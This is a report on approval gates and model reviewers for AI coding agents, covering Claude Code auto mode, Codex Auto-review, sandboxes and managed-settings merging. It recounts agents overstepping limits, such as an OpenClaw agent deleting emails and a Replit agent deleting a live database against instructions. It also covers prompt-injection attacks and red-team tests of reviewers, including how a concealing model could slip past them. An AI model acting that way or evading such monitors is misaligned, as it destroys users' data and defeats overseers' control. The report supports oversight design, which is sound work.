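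Payment law has had such permissions for years. Under the European Commission's rules, a bank may skip the full check for online payments of up to €30, as long as the customer has spent no more than €100 in this way, or made no more than five such payments in a row, since the last full check. The bank may also skip the check for payees on the customer's trusted list, but adding a payee to that list requires the full check. By contrast, agent products often let the user save a permanent rule with a single keypress at the prompt, the same effort as approving one command.

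### When nobody answers

An approval needs two time limits. The first is how long a request waits for an answer, which the Microsoft sample that requires two approvals sets at 30 minutes. The second is how long an approval stays valid if the agent doesn't act on it at once. UT Austin's lecture uses 15 minutes, and Tsipursky suggests that a narrow permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. Without the second limit, an agent could use an employee's approval from Monday to buy pumps on Friday, when the budget is gone.

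Some requests have to wait much longer because the right person is on holiday or in another time zone. Cloudflare's guide has sample code for an expense claim that sends a reminder after four hours, passes the claim to a manager after 24 hours and times out after seven days. The code treats the timeout as an error, so the firm doesn't pay. However, the first and simplest example in the same guide processes the expense after the wait without checking that an approval arrived. If the wait ends with an empty answer, as the later example assumes, code copied from the simple version would pay claims that nobody had approved.

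Claude Code has a countdown for deletions of critical directories, which as of 24 November 2026 include the user's home directory, the top level of the file system and the current working folder. According to Anthropic, if the agent tries to delete one of these in auto mode, or in the mode that skips most prompts, the terminal displays a prompt for two minutes. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and tells the model what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is present can take as long as they like to decide. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. This lets the agent continue other work overnight instead of waiting at a prompt until morning.

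In many runs, no person is present, for example when a script starts the agent on a schedule. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts such runs in manual mode unless the developer has chosen another mode. It denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has allowed it beforehand with a rule or supplied a program that answers the requests. Before that version, some of these runs could start in auto mode. OpenClaw's June 2026 documentation describes a similar default, which denies a request if no approval screen is available.

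Engineers say software fails closed if it stops when a control can't work, and fails open if it carries on without the control. The principle in UT Austin's lecture is never to treat an unavailable operator as permission. Failing closed can stop a job halfway at three in the morning, and a developer who is tired of this may write a broad "allow" rule that removes the gate. The lecture suggests that a blocked run should leave behind the reason it stopped, the state of the system and a new proposal ready for approval, so that a person can deal with it in the morning without starting again.

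### Gates that exist only as instructions

If a gate is only an instruction in the conversation, the software performs none of these steps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails without waiting for her approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

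The same workflow had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. According to Yue, the shortened version no longer contained the instruction to wait. Ahmed (2026) gives the same account in Fortune, in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Both articles rely on Yue's posts, which are good evidence that the deletion happened but weaker evidence of the cause. She also wrote that she had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and might have missed one.

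An enforced gate on deleting email would have held the first deletion for approval regardless of what had happened to the conversation, because the software stores the gate's rules outside it. OpenClaw's documentation describes such a gate for commands, but neither article mentions one on Yue's inbox. Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule. But a note in memory is still text for the model to read, the same kind of safeguard that had just failed.

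Anthropic warns of the same problem in Claude Code. If a user in auto mode writes "don't push", the model reviewer blocks attempts to upload code, which makes the instruction stronger than one that only the agent reads. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the instruction can be lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a "deny" rule.

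An instruction can also fail while it is still in the conversation. When the Replit agent deleted the live database in July 2025, the project was under a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the user, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, had told the agent not to change any code without permission. When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated explicit instructions. This suggests that the instruction was still in the conversation, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

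The freeze had no effect on what the agent could do, because the agent still had access to the live database. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and live databases "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases creates a boundary rather than an approval gate. This is probably the better choice for an agent that is still developing an application, since such an agent rarely needs to touch customers' data.

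### Proving who approved

Even an enforced gate has to check who is answering. A "yes" in the agent's own chat could come from anyone who can write there, possibly including the agent. Many systems therefore send the request out of band, meaning through a separate channel that the agent shouldn't be able to reach, such as an app on the approver's phone. But if the approver copies a code from the phone into the chat, the code shows only that somebody had the phone, and an agent under an attacker's control could use the code for a different action.

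A passkey gives stronger evidence. The approver's phone or hardware key holds a secret and uses it to sign data sent by the approval system, without revealing the secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* argues that people should have to touch a hardware key to approve high-risk actions, because criminals can intercept approvals sent to phones. The writer, a product manager at Yubico, has an obvious interest because the company sells hardware keys, but the technical point is sound. If the signed data includes the digest of the order, the signature can't authorise a different order.

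The device doesn't display what it signs, however. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the approver sees only what the web page or app displays, so a deceptive page could show four pumps while the key signs for 40. Software that the agent can't alter has to produce the display. In their experiments, once the card was trustworthy, showing it on a second device gave no measurable protection beyond showing it on the agent's own machine. The second device would matter if an attacker controlled that machine, and it also provides the signature for the record. A firm with a limited budget should probably make the card trustworthy before buying keys.

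Biometric checks such as face scans have the same limitation. On 28 October 2026, Oracle announced plans to let firms require a biometric check by an authorised employee before an agent carries out a sensitive operation. Tsipursky objects that a scan identifies the person but does not show what they saw, what they authorised or when the authorisation ends. In the pump example, the same employee would pass the scan at 10:00 and at 10:02, even though the order had grown tenfold. A scan or signature also does not show that the employee read the card, and people who see many prompts often approve them without reading.

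The firm has to keep the full order as the employee saw it, with the signature and the time, for use in an investigation. The digest alone is not enough because nobody can reconstruct the order from it.

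## How well people catch dangerous actions, and what happens when a model reviews instead

A gate can tie an approval to the right action and still fail because nobody reads the prompt. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people read these prompts. It did so to explain why auto mode, in which a model reviews actions instead of the user, was about to become the default in Claude Code.

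### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They answered permission prompts while working on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

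The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the model had allowed.

| | Model reviewer blocked | Model reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

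Suppose a firm runs a command only if both reviewers allow it. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the model stopped alone. To catch those six, the firm would need a prompt for every action.

People did particularly badly on the 116 commands that the model missed. The testers refused 6 of them, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. Some commands probably didn't look dangerous to either a person or a model. A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, and these two seem to miss the same commands.

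The study also measures approval fatigue, the tendency of people who answer many prompts to stop reading them. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The model's refusal rate stayed flat. But each tester met only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized when the command appeared. Testers who approve everything reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop may reflect carelessness that was there from the start.

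The 17% is arguably the more worrying figure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands in six, and fatigue can't explain that. A firm that cuts the number of prompts should expect some improvement, but not a reliable reviewer. (Even a 13.6% chance of a catch can justify a prompt if the possible loss is large: in the earlier example of a storage volume without a backup, the prompt would be worth $6.80 and cost $2.)

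This result may not carry over to real work. Anthropic sells the product that won, so the choice of test deserves scrutiny, though the gap is far too large to be chance. The more serious problem is that the testers weren't working on their own systems. Someone who approves a destructive command in a vendor's test environment loses nothing, and may reasonably assume that the environment is disposable. A developer with a live customer database might look harder. But the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, so having something to lose evidently doesn't ensure careful review.

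The head-to-head figures also leave out safe commands, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. To judge the model reviewer, we also need to know how often it blocks ordinary work. Anthropic measured that separately, on different actions and with an earlier model.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, they reject 39%.

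The 97% approval rate doesn't show on its own that people approve commands without reading them. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's model reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and that isn't taken as a sign of inattention. The 39% doesn't measure how often people spot danger either, because the refusal option in Anthropic's plan prompt, "No, keep planning", is also how users ask for changes. But the contrast does suggest that people engage much more with a plain-language proposal that comes once per task than with one more shell command in a long series.

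Some users may also be shifting from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This is still oversight, but an interruption can come too late, as it would have at PocketOS.

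Anthropic also compared harmful actions in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

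These shares cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. In addition, a model grader may overlook the same harms as a model reviewer, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

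### What independent studies found

People approved things without reading them long before there were AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some of the earlier research. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

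The design of the display mattered a lot in an experiment that Hossain and colleagues ran with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but an earlier step filled the file with raw invoice rows, which the request alone doesn't show.

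| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

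Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The final step, which only organised the facts better, may have had no effect. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Most products are near the top of this table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line.

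Even with the best display, the volunteers approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. The conditions favoured them, because half of all requests were unsafe and they soon had reason to be suspicious. They also refused 14% of the safe requests. If a real reviewer behaved the same way and one request in 1,000 was unsafe, the reviewer would refuse about 142 safe requests in every 1,000 and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the unsafe one. No firm would tolerate that for long, and a reviewer who refused fewer requests would presumably catch fewer unsafe ones.

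*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and 94% of the required actions still went ahead.

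This is over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, but the tasks were very different. Yan used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in ordinary language, and the participants were supervising the agent rather than doing their own work. "Overreach" also meant any action outside the task, whether or not it was harmful. When every action needed approval, 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was away.

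In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left people to decide the other ten. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so there is no sign that removing the routine prompts made people more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began and blocked only about 40%. They mostly set their rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so its comparison is weaker than the second group's.

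Reviewers are poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants were reviewing finished work rather than proposed actions, but the mental task is similar. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

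Some of those tasks contained an obvious failure, which put people on their guard only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one uneventful task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown participants their results. Practice could account for some of this increase, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and seems worth trying.

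People do worse still when an agent is misleading them. In the experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios. A full record of the agent's steps doesn't solve this. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading such records missed small errors with large effects.

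Evidence from real use is less controlled but fits the pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read the prompts carefully.

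Together, the independent results suggest that 13.6% is low for a person who has a clear description and some time, but quite believable for a person who is busy coding and sees a line of shell text. People didn't catch close to 89% in any of them, though none used the same test.

### How a model reviewer decides

Claude Code applies its permission rules first. As of 24 November 2026, it then allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the model reviewer.

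The choice of what to show the reviewer is the most interesting part of the design. It gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The software removes the agent's own messages, because an agent that wants to finish a task can write a persuasive reason why a deletion is safe. It also removes the results that tools return, since a web page or file may contain text planted to manipulate whichever model reads it. (This is called prompt injection. A separate check scans tool results before the agent itself reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.)

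When this material is hidden and the agent asks to cancel a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. But when Anthropic tried showing the reviewer everything, the reviewer did worse. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The reviewer described in Anthropic's engineering post is a model that works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The post gives error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

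| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user allowed. The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. That trade is probably right for a product, because at the first stage's false alarm rate of 8.5%, the reviewer would block one ordinary call in 12 and users would turn it off. But the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

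Anthropic has made sending code or secrets to an outside destination a hard denial, meaning the reviewer should refuse even if the user asks for it. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

After any other block, the agent is told the action was refused and looks for a safer way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return until the user approves the pending action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work, according to Anthropic's November documentation. The software also refuses an action if the reviewer returns no verdict.

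The most suspicious actions go to a human, which is slightly odd given that humans did so much worse than the model in the study. But the prompt reappears only after the model has objected several times, so the human has a warning that the testers didn't have.

### Where model reviewers fail

Auto mode seems weakest on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 37% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reached the reviewer. Among the actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

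Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the 17% because they deliberately chose hard cases, which seems fair. Their result also fits Anthropic's finding that the reviewer usually errs by misjudging the user's consent. Ji and colleagues' test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the reviewing model and its rules. Whichever version a firm runs, an agent with vague instructions gets much less protection than the headline figures suggest.

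Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the attacks that got past the reviewer with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. When Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the attacks it had seen.

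Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the approval prompts and the reviewer switched off. Because the models resisted almost every attempt on their own, the test is weak evidence about the reviewer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that a security researcher later in August reported getting past auto mode in most of a small number of trials.

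What a command does depends on the project's files, so a reviewer that reads only text has the same limit as a saved rule for running tests, and a better model won't remove that limit. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for rebuilding a program, which removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It gives the model reviewer a short report of what the command did, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems they tested. The new system wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the harmful ones from outside. One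 of the six existing systems was auto mode, but it ran with a different reviewing model from its usual one, so its score may not reflect the product. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also did better once they could see more than the request. But a trial run works only for effects the software can reverse, which rules out real payments and sent emails.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a model reviews only the actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, typically because they cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. The model approved 713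 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from November and a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Shown |
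| Results from tools | Hidden | Shown where relevant |
| Can look things up before deciding | Not described | Yes, read-only |
| After repeated blocks | Human prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

OpenAI's reviewer can check whether a job number came from a real search, which Anthropic's can't. But it also reads text that an attacker or an overeager agent may have written to influence it. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same tasks, and Trajectory Labs' results don't provide one. In Trajectory Labs' test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no review. The underlying models differed, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results were published.

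Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. It approved 99.1% of real requests, so it wrongly blocked at most 0.9%. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. A model that was hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

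### The case for sandboxes

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode launched, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to using a model as the reviewer. A model reviewer is non-deterministic, so it may allow an action once and block the same action another time, and Willison remained unconvinced by any defence against prompt injection that relies on one. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, because a sandbox applies fixed rules. He also pointed to a gap in the reviewer's default rules, which let an agent install software packages a project already lists. Such an installation looks routine even if someone has tampered with the package.

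There is a good argument for this preference. Accidents happen only as often as the agent makes mistakes, so a reviewer that stops 93% of them removes most of the problem, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. Stopping the run after three blocks in a row lowers the attacker's chance to about 20% for that run, but the attacker may have other targets. If the agent is in a sandbox with no route to the outside, repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

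When the tester study came out in August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. He noted that the reviewer had still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and said he would like more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He planned to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Much useful work needs one or the other. For example, an agent has to reach a shared server to deliver code to it.

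The usual reply to Willison is that a firm can use both a sandbox and a model reviewer, as existing products allow. In Codex, the sandbox contains most commands, and the reviewer judges requests to act outside it. In Claude Code, the two are separate settings that can run together. When both are on, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the reviewer judges them along with the command, and an approval opens those sites for that command only. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

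Combining a sandbox with a reviewer is sensible, but it answers only part of the objection. A fallible reviewer still decides which actions may leave the sandbox, and those matter most because they can send data out or change a live system. If the sandbox contains customer records, one wrong approval can release them. The combination works best when the firm also follows Willison's suggestion to keep such records out of the agent's reach, so that a wrong approval exposes little.

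People then make the few decisions that remain. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. None of these studies tested a person who sees three prompts in 10,000 actions. Such a person might give each prompt the attention that users now give to plans. But Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seemed to lose their alertness after a single uneventful task, and this person would go through thousands of actions without a prompt. A firm that relies on rare prompts could test whether its staff stay alert by occasionally inserting harmless fake ones, as the researchers did with the testers, and counting how many the staff refuse.

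## How software locks a default setting

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, sees only the actions that the settings send for review, and those settings usually come from several places. In the storage example, the firm's administrator may require approval for deleting a volume, while the employee once answered "yes, and don't ask again", which saved a rule allowing it. The software has to combine these settings into one decision before the agent's next deletion, and how it combines them determines whether the administrator's gate is locked.

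### Taking the strictest answer

The simplest method that produces a lock is to take the strictest answer. Put the three outcomes in order,

allow < ask < deny

and let s₁ to sₙ stand for the outcomes that n sources give for one action. The outcome in force is

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A maximum is never smaller than any of its inputs, so if the administrator's source gives "ask", the result is "ask" or "deny", whatever the other sources contain. A user can still tighten the gate by adding "deny". The order in which the program reads the sources doesn't affect the result, so a mistake in the order can't weaken the gate.

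Many programs instead read their settings files in order, with later files overriding earlier ones. If the user's file comes last, this works well for a colour scheme, which should follow the user's preference, but badly for an approval gate, which the user could then switch off.

| Organisation | User | Strictest wins | User's file last | Organisation's file last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | allow | ask | allow | ask |
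| ask | deny | deny | deny | ask |
| allow | ask | ask | ask | allow |

If the user's file comes last, the user can remove the gate, as in the first row. Putting the organisation's file last prevents that, but it also overrides a user who chose a stricter setting, as in the other two rows. Only the strictest-wins rule prevents people from loosening the gate while still letting them tighten it.

The rule does not lock built-in defaults. Most sources contain nothing about most actions, and when no rule matches an action, agents typically fall back on a built-in default, which may be "ask". If the user adds an "allow" rule, that rule applies instead of the default. An administrator who saw the prompt appear in testing, and so wrote no rule, has not locked the gate. To lock it, the administrator has to write "ask" explicitly.

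Strictest-wins also makes exceptions awkward. If a project's file contains "deny" for a command that one team needs, the administrator can't override it by adding "allow" at a higher level, so somebody has to find the "deny" and narrow it. The rule also works only for settings whose values can be ranked by strictness. Language models and login methods have no such ranking, so the program has to pick one source for settings like these. Real products therefore mix several methods, and an administrator who assumes that one method applies to every setting can leave an approval gate open.

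### Codex: requirements, defaults and groups

In OpenAI's Codex, users can change managed defaults but not requirements. According to OpenAI's documentation of 6 June 2026, the defaults override the user's settings file and any options the user types when starting the program, so every session begins with the administrator's values.

Requirements limit which values a user can choose for a setting. For instance, an administrator can list the approval policies that users may choose and leave out "never", under which Codex doesn't ask for approval. If a user's settings contain "never" anyway, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. Without the notice, a user who suddenly gets approval prompts might take them for a fault and look for a way to get rid of them.

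A list of permitted values also holds up better over time than a list of forbidden ones. Codex has permission profiles, which are named bundles of access rights. Once an administrator lists the permitted profiles, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Banning only the loosest current profile would leave users free to choose an equally loose one added in the next release. However, Codex does not constrain any setting the administrator leaves out.

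For commands, Codex uses the strictest-wins rule. An administrator's rule can set a command to "prompt" or "forbidden" (Codex's terms for "ask" and "deny") but never to "allow". In a note on the code change that introduced these rules, an engineer at OpenAI (2026) wrote that a requirement to always allow a command made no sense. The engineer added that Codex could safely merge the administrator's rules with everyone else's because it already applied the most restrictive decision. An administrator's "allow" could not have overridden a user's "deny", so it could not have guaranteed that a command was allowed.

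Codex applies a different rule to its other requirements. For each setting, it uses the first of these sources that contains a value: OpenAI's cloud service, the software a firm uses to manage its Mac computers, or a system file on the machine. Suppose the cloud policy permits both a read-only sandbox mode and one that can also write to the project, while the system file permits only the read-only mode. Codex applies the cloud policy, so users may choose the looser mode. Whoever wrote the system file might well have expected the stricter limit to apply.

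The most serious trap arises when a user belongs to more than one group, because an administrator can write different cloud requirements for each. As of June 2026, Codex applied only the first group policy that matched the user and did not fill its gaps from later ones. In OpenAI's example, the first policy limits only the sandbox and a later one limits only approvals. If a firm used the first for contractors and the second for database engineers, someone who was both would get the sandbox limit but no approval limit from these policies.

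| | Contractors (first match) | Database engineers (later match) | In force | If Codex combined both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Read-only | No limit | Read-only | Read-only |
| Approval policy | No limit | "Never" not permitted | No limit | "Never" not permitted |

This person can switch off the approval prompts, even though they belong to a group that the firm's policy forbids from doing so. Each policy is correct by itself, so an administrator who tests it with an account in only one group will find nothing wrong.

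In this case the read-only sandbox still limits the damage. The opposite order would be worse, because if the first match limited only approvals, the user could choose full access with no sandbox. Many of Codex's prompts appear when the agent tries to leave the sandbox, so removing it would probably remove those prompts too, even though the approval policy still looked strict.

The safest fix is to write every group's policy in full, including the limits that all groups share. A firm can also put the shared limits in the system file on each machine, because Codex uses lower-ranked sources to fill in settings that the cloud policy leaves out. The firm should then test the result with an account that belongs to several groups. On 31 May 2026, an OpenAI engineer merged the third of five planned changes to how Codex handles cloud settings (joeflorencio-openai, 2026, *Add cloud-managed config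 layer support*), so the group rule may differ in current versions.

### Claude Code: one source or all of them

Anthropic's Claude Code ranks the organisation's managed settings above everything else. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* (copy from 31 August 2026), user and project settings files cannot override a managed value. Most settings follow the method in the last column of the first table, where the organisation's file comes last.

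A managed value doesn't always lock a setting, though. An administrator can choose the permission mode that sessions start in, but users can still switch to auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the firm wants people to review the agent's actions themselves, the administrator must also disable auto mode through a separate setting. Setting only the starting mode is similar to setting a managed default in Codex.

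By default, Claude Code applies users' and projects' permission rules alongside the organisation's. It checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so an employee's "allow" can't override an administrator's "ask", but it can remove a prompt that came only from the built-in default. Administrators can prevent this with a lock that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the organisation's managed ones. As Anthropic describes it, the lock makes no exception for stricter rules, so Claude Code would also ignore a "deny" rule that a user had added as a precaution.

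An organisation can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's web console, through device management software, or in a file on each machine. If more than one source contains settings, Claude Code by default uses only the highest-ranked one, and the console ranks highest.

This can surprise a firm, much as Codex's group policies can. Suppose the firm keeps a file on every laptop that requires approval to delete storage volumes. Somebody then uses the web console to set everyone's language model. Because the console now contains one setting, Claude Code takes its whole policy from the console and ignores the file. The approval rule stops applying on every laptop that receives the console's settings, although nobody edited it. Codex would have kept the rule because it fills in missing settings from lower-ranked sources.

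Claude Code gives no warning when it skips a source, but since version 2.1.242 its status command lists the skipped sources. An administrator should check that list on a real machine every time the firm changes how it delivers its settings.

The same version introduced an option to merge all the managed sources. When it is on, Claude Code combines lists of rules and applies the strictest value from any source for each lock, such as the one that disables the mode that skips most prompts. For most other settings, it still uses the value from the highest-ranked source. Merging would have kept the approval rule on deletions in the example. But the combined list also includes "allow" rules from the lower-ranked sources, and these can remove prompts that only the built-in default required. Anthropic therefore advises firms to merge only if an administrator controls every source.

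For a few settings, a stricter value applies no matter which source sets it. One controls whether the model reviewer checks shell commands in place of the user while the agent is planning. Any administrator's source or the developer's own settings can turn this off, which gives the developer more prompts. Anthropic notes that a value in a lower-priority source can only deny. Administrators would have a simpler job if all settings that affect a gate worked this way, and it isn't obvious why only some do.

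### GitHub's single lock

GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code, announced its first lock in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, dated 17 June 2026. The lock lets an administrator stop GitHub's Copilot assistant from automatically skipping permission prompts in Copilot's command-line tool and the code editor VS Code. The administrator adds one setting to a file in a private repository, and Copilot applies it to everyone licensed through the firm's enterprise account.

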